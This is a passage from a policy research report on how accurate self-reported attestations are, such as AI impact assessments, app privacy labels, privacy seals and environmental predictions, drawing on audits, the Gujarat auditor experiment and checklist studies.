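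For most of the 46, the department's reason was essentially that the AI only supports a decision and is not its principal basis. One is a Palantir tool that helps deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department says the tool's outputs are "limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for any significant decision. That may be correct, but an officer looking for someone may well act on an address, so an outsider would need to see how officers use the tool before accepting the exemption.

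An exemption like this is itself an attestation. An official states that a system does not meet the definition of high-impact, so the impact assessment that might have tested that statement never takes place. The Australian pilot form had a similar exemption for projects with only low risk ratings.

Immigration agents had been using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from their faces and fingerprints, since May 2025 without a finished impact assessment, even though it was rated high-impact. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring such uses into compliance or stop them.

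After the deadline, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies. FedScoop's *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* reports that those that had met the requirements included the Labor and State departments, NASA, Veterans Affairs, the General Services Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency. Others had reclassified some of their uses or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. Homeland Security and the Justice Department were among those lagging, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. FedScoop noted that the deadline had led some agencies to change their own published entries before the government-wide inventory for 2025 came out later that month.

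Reclassifying a use can raise an agency's compliance rate without any new testing. Suppose a department has 97 uses that OMB would presume to be high-impact and has completed the required practices for 40 of them, a compliance rate of 41%. If officials then exempt 46 of the unfinished ones, the rate rises to 78% (40 of 51). Some of these exemptions may be justified, since a broad presumption will cover some harmless tools, but readers can't tell which ones from the rate alone.

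The boundary of the high-impact category can also move for the whole government at once. In January, Immigration and Customs Enforcement rated its tool for screening résumés and scoring job applicants as high-impact. In August, the federal personnel office advised agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Agencies that follow this advice will have fewer assessments to complete, so their coverage could improve even if they do nothing else.

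These changes are hard to follow from year to year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report any waivers they grant. But Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* warns that the inventories are self-reported and never fully consistent, and that some offices are unsure what to include. Some agencies do not give each use a unique identifier. If a use disappears from the high-impact list, a reader may be unable to tell whether the agency retired, exempted or renamed it.

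### What the filings leave out

Even complete filings may contain little that helps anyone find a fault. Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it. The register has structured fields for matters such as a system's purpose, users, developer, data sources and results, but departments mostly filled them with descriptions of what the technology can do and how much time it should save.

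Many entries did not mention errors, risks or limitations, even for systems that classify or summarise documents, which inevitably make some mistakes. About a quarter did not specify the system's data practices, and others had only a phrase such as "internal documents". Departments rarely described how they train staff to interpret the output or recognise when it is wrong.

One of the more serious examples is Fuzzy Search, which the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Yet its entry has almost nothing about how officers review a flag, which matters more to a traveller who shares a suspect's name than the technical description does. A reader cannot tell whether a match is only a hint to the officer or automatically leads to a search.

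The register is also incomplete. It lists only 42 organisations, although the federal government has more than 200 departments and agencies. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, a tool the immigration department has used to process visa and permit applications and that critics have questioned for years. The department may have left it out or listed it under another name. Either way, someone whose application went through Chinook could not look the tool up.

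Few entries in the register had a completed Algorithmic Impact Assessment, Canada's scored questionnaire. Das and colleagues also cite an earlier count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a published government assessment. These figures have the same weakness as the New York count. The questionnaire is compulsory only for systems involved in decisions about clients, and 86% of the systems in the register are for government employees. A tool that helps an officer judge a visa application probably needs an assessment even though it is internal, but a chatbot that drafts employees' emails probably doesn't. To calculate a real compliance rate, someone would have to decide which systems the rule covers.

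Filings can also be copies. The 18 audit reports that the Cornell students found in New York included only 13 different documents, because some employers had posted the same report as their vendor. The city lets employers pool their data with others that use the same model, but each must contribute its own data and publish its own report. A vendor's general results may not hold for a particular employer, whose applicants could be different. Comparing the wording of filings would be an easy way to look for copying elsewhere, such as in the transparency statements that Australian federal agencies must publish about their use of AI.

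### From coverage to detection

None of these counts included a test of the AI systems themselves, so they can't show whether completing the forms helps find faults. In principle, researchers could test systems with and without completed forms and compare the results. The tax office, for example, had 11 models with an ethics assessment and 32 without.

If the 11 turned out to be more accurate, however, the form might have had little effect. Ten of them were recent models, built when the tools and the staff's experience may have been better. The 11 also shared two assessments, so the comparison would rest on only two completed forms. A similar comparison at Homeland Security would be biased in the opposite direction. Officials exempt systems that they consider less risky, so if the exempted systems had fewer faults, the reason could be that the officials had chosen well.

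A more direct approach would start with completed forms. Auditors could take the ten recent tax office models that have an ethics assessment, run the bias tests the office had no records of, and compare the results with what staff wrote on the forms.

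## Accuracy checks: self-reported answers compared with independent measurement

Researchers have compared self-reported answers with independent measurements in fields where measuring is easier. They have revisited finished building projects to see whether the predicted environmental effects occurred, recorded the data apps send out, and tested websites that display a privacy seal.

### Environmental predictions

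Once a project is finished, anyone with the right instruments can check the predictions in its environmental impact assessment (EIA). If a developer predicted that a new road would add three decibels of noise at a nearby house, a neighbour can measure the actual increase.

Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions for 28 UK projects, using site visits, interviews and documents. They could audit only 488 of the predictions (56%). Of these, they judged 383 (79%) accurate or nearly accurate and 105 (21%) inaccurate.

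The 79% covers only the predictions that the researchers could audit. Of all 865 predictions, 44% were accurate or nearly so, 12% were inaccurate and 44% remained unknown. The true accuracy could be anywhere from 44% to 88%.

Vague predictions can also look accurate. Paul Culhane compared 239 impacts forecast in 29 US environmental impact statements with what happened. Few forecasts were clearly wrong, but only 30% of the impacts were close to their forecasts without qualification. Almost as many counted as accurate mainly because the forecast was vague. For example, a forecast of "some effect on local wildlife" would be right whether the project disturbed a few birds or thousands.

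An Australian audit had worse results. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments* reports that R.C. Buckley reviewed 181 environmental impact statements and found the predictions less than 50% accurate. This could mean fewer than half of the predictions were right, or that predicted and measured amounts typically differed by a factor of two or more, so the figure is hard to compare with the British one.

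Many predictions also assume that the developer will act to reduce the harm, for example by building a noise barrier or replanting a wetland. Singh and co-authors reviewed EIA reports from seven countries and found that the reports often treated such measures as effective without evidence. According to their summary, *Environmental impact assessments around the world do not meet scientific standards*, the reports did this even for some measures that they described ambiguously or that nobody had clearly committed to carry out. The consultants who wrote the reports made most of the judgements about which impacts were important and did not clearly explain them.

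The review does not show how often the measures failed, only that evidence was lacking. The Australian pilot form for AI had a similar weakness, because teams could lower a risk rating by counting controls they had only planned.

Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004), in *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, found that research on environmental impact assessments had focused overwhelmingly on whether assessments follow the expected procedure, and much less on whether they achieve their purpose.

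### Privacy labels on Apple's store

App privacy labels are closer to a yes/no attestation than an EIA is. Apple has required them since December 2020 and Google since 2022. The developer fills in a form stating which types of data the app collects and why, and the store shows the answers to people before they install it. Researchers can run the app, record what it sends over the internet and compare this with the form.

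The newest check covers apps for the Apple Vision Pro, a headset that can track its wearer's hands and eyes. In *AVP-Inspect*, Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026) built a system that clicks through apps automatically, and used it to run 324 apps for up to 20 minutes each. They compared each app's traffic with its privacy policy, its label and its privacy manifest, a machine-readable file that Apple uses to review apps. Of the 247 apps that sent any data, 188 (76%) had at least one violation in these documents. Developers had not properly disclosed 61% of the privacy-related data flows.

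The researchers counted 1,785 violations in the labels alone. In 1,127 of them, the developer had left out a type of data that the app collected. In the other 658, the developer had declared that the app did not collect a type of data that it did collect.

The manifest also contains a true/false item on whether the app tracks its users. Of the 84 apps with a manifest, 23 answered "false" but sent data to known tracking domains. Seven others correctly answered "true", so at most 77 apps answered "false", and about 30% or more of those answers conflicted with the traffic. Some of the 23 answers may be defensible, since traffic shows where the data went but not what the recipient did with it.

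To test their system, the researchers also explored 50 other apps by hand. The system found 151 of the 157 violations they found. Both searches used the same rules for deciding what counts as a violation, so this result shows that the system explores apps thoroughly, but not that the rules are correct.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022) fully tested 5,102 iPhone apps in an earlier study, *Lalaine*, and found wrong labels on 3,423 of them (67%). They had chosen apps that use sensitive data or whose label disagreed with the privacy policy, so the rate does not apply to the whole store.

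The tool also made mistakes. Four students explored 81 apps by hand and found 122 errors across 64 of them. The tool caught about 61% of these errors, and about one in nine of its reports was a false alarm. It ran each app for only three minutes and could not get past many login screens. Since it missed far more errors than it falsely reported, the 67% is probably too low for the apps studied.

### Privacy labels on Google's store

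Two new studies of Google's store compare an app's label with its developer's privacy policy. In *Disclosure Divergence*, Khatun and Bello (2026) found at least one inconsistency for over 90% of 6,051 Android apps. Most of the inconsistencies involved something the developer mentioned in the policy but left off the label. The comparison cannot show which document is right, because the developer wrote both. The count also depends on how the researchers read vague policies. If a policy said only that the company may share information, without naming the type, they assumed that the company shared everything it collected.

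Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues (2026), in *PrivPRISM*, found inconsistencies for 53% of 7,770 popular mobile games and 61% of 1,711 other apps. They also scanned the code for instructions that could access sensitive data, such as the user's location or financial information. The games' privacy policies disclosed 67% of these potential accesses, but the labels disclosed only 36%. Such a scan overstates the problem, because an app may never run the instruction or may keep the data on the phone.

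Comparing documents takes much less work than running the apps, and a reviewer could check an AI form the same way. If a team answers that it found no differences between groups, but its own test report contains an eight-point gap, the reviewer can find the error without access to the model.

The largest study that ran Android apps found a higher overall rate of discrepancies. In *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues downloaded 4,986 popular free apps and tested them at intervals between September 2022 and September 2023. In each of the three main rounds, about 81% of the apps behaved differently from their labels in at least one way. In the last round, 69% had a discrepancy about collecting data and 44% had one about sharing it.

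The figure for sharing is more reliable than the figure for collection. The researchers counted data as collected when the app requested it from the phone's operating system, but Google's form covers only data that leaves the phone. Many apps read the phone's temperature status without declaring it, for example, and their labels would still be correct if the reading stayed on the phone. The researchers measured sharing from network traffic, but Google does not require developers to declare some transfers, such as those to a company that processes data on their behalf. Some of the 44% may therefore have followed Google's rules, although the researchers argue that the rules are too permissive.

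Other developers declare too much. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) compared the labels of 20 apps with their code, and discussed the messaging app Signal as an example of under-reporting and Instagram as one of over-reporting. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023) found that over-reporting persisted ten months after Google's deadline. Unsure developers may think it safer to declare everything, but this makes the label less useful for comparing apps.

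All these percentages count apps with at least one error, so an app with one missing item counts the same as an app with ten. This makes the labels look less accurate than their individual answers are. Arkalakis and colleagues found that apps with discrepancies had declared, on average, about 64% of the items they should have. Someone reading one of these labels would learn most of what the app does with data but could not tell which parts were missing.

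### Websites with a privacy seal

A privacy seal is a badge that a website may display once a certifying organisation has approved the site. In the 2000s, the best-known certifier was TRUSTe, which relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined whether sites with a seal were safer than sites without one.

The study covers about half a million popular sites and uses test results from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software signed up to each site with a new email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer and looked for spyware. TRUSTe's main competitor, BBBOnLine, required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and evaluated them in more detail than TRUSTe did.

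| Sites | Number tested | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

In the invented example of 1,000 AI systems, a "yes" on the form slightly lowered the chance of a fault. Edelman applies the same Bayesian reasoning to the TRUSTe seal. About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a seal more than doubled the chance that a site was untrustworthy.

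Edelman attributes the worse results of TRUSTe's members to adverse selection, in which a seal with lax checks disproportionately attracts bad sites. The difference remained after Edelman accounted for a site's popularity and type. It also remained among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, so the complexity of members' sites could not fully explain it.

BBBOnLine's sites did better, but with only three untrustworthy sites the difference is not statistically significant. Its stricter checks were also hard to scale. It reported only 631 certificates in total, had a backlog of applications, and later closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

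Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which the paper discloses. A more important limit is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe had different standards. For example, TRUSTe did not restrict how many emails a site could send. One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, had a privacy policy that allowed it to share users' email addresses, and a test address given to the site received 485 emails a week. The owner could have answered TRUSTe's questions truthfully, and the seal would still have given visitors who trusted it false reassurance.

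TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion of an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed on average and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website before getting the seal. Both statements are compatible with Edelman's figures, because the process may have improved sites that started out worse than average, and Edelman did not observe the sites before certification. But a visitor choosing between two sites needs to know which is safer now.

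### Self-certification under Safe Harbor

The US-EU Safe Harbor agreement let American organisations receive personal data from the EU if they certified that they followed seven privacy principles. *The US Safe Harbor* (2008), a report by the consultancy Galexia, checked all 1,597 entries on the official list in October 2008. Removing duplicates, lapsed members and a few irrelevant entries left 1,109 organisations. Only 348 of these (31%) met the basic requirements of the principle on enforcement and dispute resolution. Galexia did not check the other six principles.

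The result partly depends on how strictly one reads the requirements. Galexia removed 107 organisations because it considered their dispute resolution service too expensive for consumers, and 151 because people needed a password or had to contact the organisation to see its privacy policy. If Galexia had accepted all of these, at most 606 organisations (55%) would have passed.

Anyone could have found many of the other failures in a few minutes. For 218 entries, the organisation's public privacy policy did not mention Safe Harbor. For 21 entries, the organisation named a dispute resolution service that had closed in July 2008. Galexia also found 206 organisations that claimed membership on their websites but were not current members. Private seal schemes had accredited 36 of these under their own Safe Harbor programmes, so a private seal offered little protection against false membership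 claims.

Galexia compared the certifications with public documents and found that many organisations could not support even simple statements about their own paperwork. It did not observe what the organisations did with personal data, so the 348 that passed may have handled it well or badly.

### Lies, ignorance, vague questions and outdated answers

Measurements can show that an answer is wrong, but they rarely show why. To prove that someone lied, an investigator needs evidence that the person knew the truth. Edelman describes one of the strongest cases, Gratis Internet. TRUSTe investigated the company in 2004 after users complained, and cleared it. New York's Attorney General later found that it had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, although its privacy policy promised not to.

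Other cases look suspicious but could be honest mistakes. Xiao and colleagues found 347 developers who declared that they collected data to make their app work, when the data seemed to be for advertising. People are more willing to share data for an app to work than for advertising, so developers have a reason to lie. But the researchers inferred the real purpose with a machine-learning model, and they acknowledge that some developers may carelessly treat most data collection as part of how the app works.

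Many errors in the labels arise because developers don't know what data their apps collect. Developers must declare the data that other companies' code collects in their apps, such as code that shows advertisements or records crashes. Xiong and colleagues found that only 9% of the omissions from privacy policies involved data that the developer itself collected.

Developers can also give false answers because the guides they consult are wrong. Xiao and colleagues examined 18 guides in which suppliers of third-party code explain how to fill in Apple's form. They found 14 of them faulty, including nine with incorrect information and four with information missing. In one guide, the supplier AppsFlyer claimed to collect only approximate locations, but the researchers saw exact GPS coordinates going to its server, so a developer who followed the guide would have submitted a false label.

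On Google's store, however, Arkalakis and colleagues traced 41% of the discrepancies to the app's own code rather than a supplier's. Their broader definition of data collection may explain part of the contrast with Apple's store, but developers should find it easier to check code that they wrote themselves.

Another problem is that careful people can disagree about the right answer to a vague question. Xiong and colleagues contacted the developers of 119 apps with violations and received ten replies. Five developers argued that their labels already covered the data. The developer of Space Vision considered "Crash Data" to cover everything the app sent to a crash-reporting service. But data labelled as diagnostics can include a persistent identifier that could help someone recognise the device in other apps. Whether the label is wrong depends on how much one expects people to understand from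 the word "crash".

The replies also suggest ignorance. Four developers had relied on their suppliers' documentation, and two agreed to correct or clarify their disclosures. Ten replies are too few to support much of a conclusion about developers in general.

An answer that was true when given can become outdated. Galexia reported that 477 entries on the Safe Harbor list were past their renewal date. App labels can go out of date faster, since a developer may change the app every few weeks. Between March and June 2023, 72 of the Android apps that Arkalakis and colleagues followed went from no discrepancies to at least one. Of the 3,363 apps that already had discrepancies, developers corrected them in only 81. App updates may have caused the new discrepancies, but most of the discrepancies were already there in March.

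Each of the four causes needs a different remedy. A fine may deter a liar, but it does little for a developer who trusts a supplier's faulty guide. Clearer definitions help with vague questions, and an expiry date helps with outdated answers if someone enforces it. None of these studies breaks down the errors it found by cause, so it is unclear which remedy would prevent the most.

### Which answers were more reliable

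The British EIA audit is the best evidence in favour of self-reported statements. About four in five of the predictions that were specific enough to check were right or nearly right. Specific wording may encourage more careful work and lets others find the remaining errors, though it does not make people better informed. An AI form could have teams report the error rate for each group instead of whether they assessed fairness.

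Answers about an organisation's own work also seem more reliable than answers about a supplier's product, at least on Apple's store. Xiong and colleagues found far fewer false denials about data that went to the developer than about data that went to other companies. The difference may arise because apps send more data to other companies, so it does not prove that developers answer more accurately about their own code. To settle this, researchers would need to report the share of each kind of data flow that developers declared correctly.

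Denials deserve particular caution. A developer who knows of one case can truthfully declare that an app collects location data, but needs to know what every part of the app does, including parts written by others, to declare truthfully that it does not track anyone. A "no" to the Canadian question about performance differences between groups has the same weakness.

Even statements about easily checked facts were unreliable when nobody checked them. An organisation can easily find out whether its Safe Harbor membership is current, yet 206 organisations misstated this on their websites, and many of the false claims had lasted for years.

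### From data flows to model behaviour

None of these error rates applies directly to AI forms. Many app developers work alone or in small teams, and the stores accept their answers with little checking. A government department may have lawyers, a review process and only a few AI systems to describe, so it could answer more carefully, but its staff face harder questions. An app developer can find out whether an app sends location data by recording its traffic for an afternoon, while a team checking whether its model treats people fairly must first choose a definition of fairness and the groups to compare.

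The evidence from apps probably applies best to purchased AI systems, because a department that buys a model depends on the vendor's documents just as an app developer depends on a supplier's guide. If 14 of 18 suppliers could not correctly describe which data their own code collects, a department should not assume that a vendor's description of its model's accuracy is right.

Measuring a model's behaviour is also more complicated than measuring emissions or data flows. An inspector can take a second pollution reading at the same chimney, as researchers did in the Gujarat auditor trial, and compare it with a legal limit. One recorded transmission is enough to prove that an app sends data its developer denied collecting, but one wrong decision by a model proves almost nothing, because every useful model makes some mistakes.

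Suppose a model wrongly rejects 10% of applicants in one group and 12% in another. A tester would need about 3,800 cases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level. With 200 cases from each, the test would usually miss the gap, and the team could truthfully answer that it had found no difference. By contrast, 20 minutes of recording can reveal most of an app's undeclared data flows.

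The tester also needs to know the right decision in each case. This is nearly impossible for some systems, such as hiring tools, because an employer never finds out how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job. Other systems take only staff time to check. With the Canadian model that sorts employment insurance claims, staff could take a random sample of 400 files labelled "no change" and recalculate the benefits by hand. If 40 of the labels were wrong, the department could report that about 90% of such labels are correct, give or take three percentage points. The department already describes random manual spot checks on its form, so it may have some of this data.

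## Experiments on auditors, checklists and assessment templates

Comparing answers with measurements shows how many answers are wrong, but not what would make people answer more accurately or whether answering changes anything. Finding that out requires changing the process and observing the effects. Researchers have done this with environmental auditors in India and, less rigorously, with safety checklists in operating theatres. A small classroom study is the closest equivalent for AI forms.

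### Auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced a yearly environmental audit for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports.

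Audit prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. Factories that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At these prices, an auditor who took and analysed every sample would usually have lost money.

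The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of the factories for a reformed system and left the others as they were. Under the reform, each factory had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. In unannounced visits called back-checks, staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

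Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also back-checked some of the factories outside the reform, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gas, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Readings just below the limit were probably convenient to invent because they passed without looking suspiciously good.

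The pattern was similar for other pollutants. The table uses Duflo and colleagues' estimates for all pollutants combined. The last row assumes that auditors never reported a clean reading as too high, so the real figures may be somewhat worse.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
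| Gap in percentage points | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit was over it | 34% | 8% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. With ordinary auditors, the chance of a violation was 44% overall and still 34% when the auditor reported a reading within the limit. Under the reform, it was 39% overall and 8% after such a report, a drop similar to the one after a pass on the real test in the invented example of 1,000 AI systems.

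The same audit firms gave much more accurate answers on the same form once the factory no longer chose and paid them and someone might repeat their measurements. In the second year, 15 firms worked in both groups at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two groups and found that firms reported readings as within the limit 18 percentage points less often at the reformed factories. The audit regulation fixed a standard report format that the reform left unchanged, so neither better auditors nor different paperwork explains the difference.

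About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed factories than at the others. Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The rise was small because the cuts came mainly from the dirtiest factories, which were also the most likely to face severe penalties. When an inspection found pollution more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in over 70% of cases. For pollution up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in less than 10% of cases. More accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour where a penalty was likely to follow.

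The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty. The estimate depends partly on extremely high readings from a few factories outside the reform, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since those factories had long records of violations.

The experiment also tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution at the reformed factories jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the auditors of all those factories became eligible at the same time. Some of the changes probably work only together. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers.

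The conflict of interest is more direct with most AI forms than it was in the Gujarat audits, because the team that wants the system fills in the form itself. A government could copy the Gujarat reform by having a central office choose and pay the testers, then repeat a fifth of their tests. But if a form records only whether the team has a way of measuring fairness, it contains no measurement to repeat.

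### Surgical checklists

A surgical safety checklist is closer to a yes/no form, because the people doing the work confirm their own steps. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, which the surgeon, nurses and anaesthetist go through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating theatre.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared patients before and after they introduced a checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, including a large teaching hospital in Toronto and a rural one in Tanzania. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, made a similar comparison for almost every hospital in the province that performs surgery.

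| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before the checklist | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Operations after it | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Death rate | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complication rate | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

The eight hospitals' results were impressive enough that thousands of hospitals adopted the checklist. In Ontario, neither change was statistically significant. After hospitals there introduced the checklist, the odds of dying could have been anywhere from 20% lower to 3% higher. The checklist may have saved some lives, but the data are hard to reconcile with deaths falling by almost half.

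Neither study had a control group, so other changes at the hospitals could have affected both results. Each hospital in the first study also had more help, with a local project leader, management support, a full-time data collector and visits from the researchers to help with training. People may also work more carefully when they know someone is studying them, although complications fell whether or not an observer was in the room.

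Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist because the health ministry planned to publish how often each one used it. Nearly all ran some educational programme, but the ministry did not require formal team training. From mid-2010 onwards, the hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations.

Urbach and colleagues suspect that some of this use was superficial. They cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Patients with a fully completed checklist were much less likely to die, but this comparison is probably misleading because staff may skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are already in more danger. Similarly, Colorado hospitals reported that using a checklist was standard practice, but a statewide survey indicated inconsistent use (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015, *Suboptimal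 compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*).

Results from individual hospitals in the first study suggest how a checklist might work. At one hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Earlier trials had shown that well-timed antibiotics prevent infections, so the checklist plausibly caused some of the drop. At another hospital, staff carried out all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team briefings that came with the checklist may have helped, or the cause may have been something else.

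A randomised trial can separate these explanations better. *Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India* (2017) describes a trial of a related checklist in 60 matched pairs of health facilities in Uttar Pradesh, where staff in one group received eight months of coaching. Birth attendants in that group followed more of the recommended practices, but deaths among babies around the time of birth did not fall. Kaplan and Semrau (2026), in *The WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist*, pooled data from three randomised trials. They write that the checklist has consistently improved what staff do, with mixed results for patients' health. Better answers about a process, even true ones, may therefore not bring better outcomes.

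### Items that a team can check on the spot

One item on the surgical checklist is whether the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is on the patient and working. Anyone in the room can see the device, so someone is likely to object if a colleague says "yes" while the screen is blank. A nurse can fix the problem in seconds if the answer is "no".

A colleague who doubts a team's answer about whether an AI system is fair cannot check it by glancing at a screen, because the team first has to agree on a measure of fairness and find enough cases to test. An honest "no" could also delay the launch by months, so the team has a stronger reason to avoid giving one.

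Some surgical checklist items also detect problems in this report's sense. Before the patient leaves, the team counts the sponges, and a wrong count can reveal an unsuspected sponge still inside the patient. The item works because staff carry out the test as they answer. By contrast, the Canadian AI form's question about a documented process for bias testing refers to a test that someone may have run months earlier or only planned.

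Surgical teams also repeat their checklist for each patient, so one careless answer puts one person at risk, whereas a careless answer on an AI form could affect thousands of decisions because a team may complete the form only once.

Some questions about AI could work like the oximeter item. Before a launch, two people could confirm that the version going live is the one the team tested, or that the system's log has recorded the last decision. They could also run a fixed set of test cases and check that the error rate for each group is below an agreed limit. That would let a team check part of the fairness question on the spot, but someone would first have to choose the groups and the limit, which is difficult.

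### Three templates in a classroom

In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) had 38 students in a university course on AI and society fill in impact assessments during one 80-minute online class in March 2023. The students worked in teams of three or four, each playing a machine-learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the users. Each team used one of three templates: Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a similar form from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council, or Microsoft's template, which relies more on written answers.

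Half of the teams assessed an imaginary video chatbot that could take on any character the user described, and the other half assessed a version that interviewed job applicants. Before and after the exercise, each student listed the three issues the developers should address most carefully.

The students' first lists, made before they saw a template, already included many of the usual principles, such as accuracy, privacy, biased data, unfair treatment and transparency. The concerns they added after using a template tended to match its specific questions. Several students who used the US government form, the only one with a question about people under 18, began to worry about the chatbot's effect on children. All five students who added stereotyping had used Microsoft's template, which mentions it explicitly.

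Some students also raised issues that nobody had listed at the start, such as job losses and the need for an audit trail to trace failures. More of them suggested ways to reduce a harm instead of only naming it. Half the class changed their minds about which value was most urgent. On a five-point scale, average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, and the responsibility students assigned to machine-learning experts rose from 4.24 to 4.50.

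This is some of the most direct evidence that forms prompt people to think. It also suggests that a specific question prompts more new thoughts than a broad principle, since the students needed little reminding about fairness. By the same logic, a template can steer attention away from what it omits. The teams using the other two forms assessed the same chatbot, but their forms did not mention children.

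The evidence is thin, though. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and describe their numbers as only suggestive. With 38 students in teams of three or four, each template had at most four teams. Teammates talked to each other throughout, so the five students who added stereotyping could have come from just two teams. The study also had no comparison group that discussed the product for as long without a template, and an hour of talking about an unsettling chatbot might raise anyone's concern.

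Students thought the templates had gaps. One who used the Canadian form found no question that made the team think critically about accessibility or about which groups the system might harm most. Canada has since added questions on accessibility. Another student thought Microsoft's template did not go beyond privacy and non-discrimination. Teams assessing the general-purpose chatbot had particular trouble because the forms were designed for systems with a defined use, and the chatbot could be used as a tutor, a companion or a tool for fraud.

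Their other complaints conflicted, so a designer who fixed one problem could easily make another worse. Some disliked yes/no questions and checklists because they hid detail. Others found that open questions left too much to the respondent's imagination or made it unclear what a good answer would be. Some wanted the form to cover more kinds of harm, while others had to answer questions that did not apply to their product.

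Several students could not answer properly because they did not know enough about the system. One team made many assumptions about how people would use the chatbot and how the company would build it, partly because the system was imaginary, but real teams also fill in these forms before building anything. Users of the Canadian form struggled to see how their answers turned into a score. Within 80 minutes, one of them, a student with no stake in the product, also spotted the weakness of process claims, noting that many of the form's mitigation questions "were concerned with the existence of a procedure" and accepted an in-house one without specifying what it should contain.

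The study could not measure detection because there was no working system in which to find faults. The students became better at imagining what might go wrong, which is useful at the design stage. A team with a finished model also needs to find its actual faults, and an hour of discussion may not reveal that the model makes twice as many errors for one group as for another.

### Usability and effectiveness

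Responsible-AI tools include software, documentation templates and design guides. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) analysed 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 such tools. Most of the evaluations were small, qualitative laboratory studies that focused on usability.

Usability is how easily a particular group of people can put a tool into practice. Berman and colleagues define effectiveness as the extent to which one can show that using the tool causes a desired outcome in a given context. For example, a template for documenting datasets is usable if engineers can fill it in easily, and effective if companies that adopt it misuse data less often because of it.

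A tool can be very usable and still have no effect. This is a particular risk for yes/no forms, because features such as short questions and no need for evidence make them pleasant to complete but also easy to complete without looking at the system. Ontario's hospitals found it easy to report that they used the surgical checklist.

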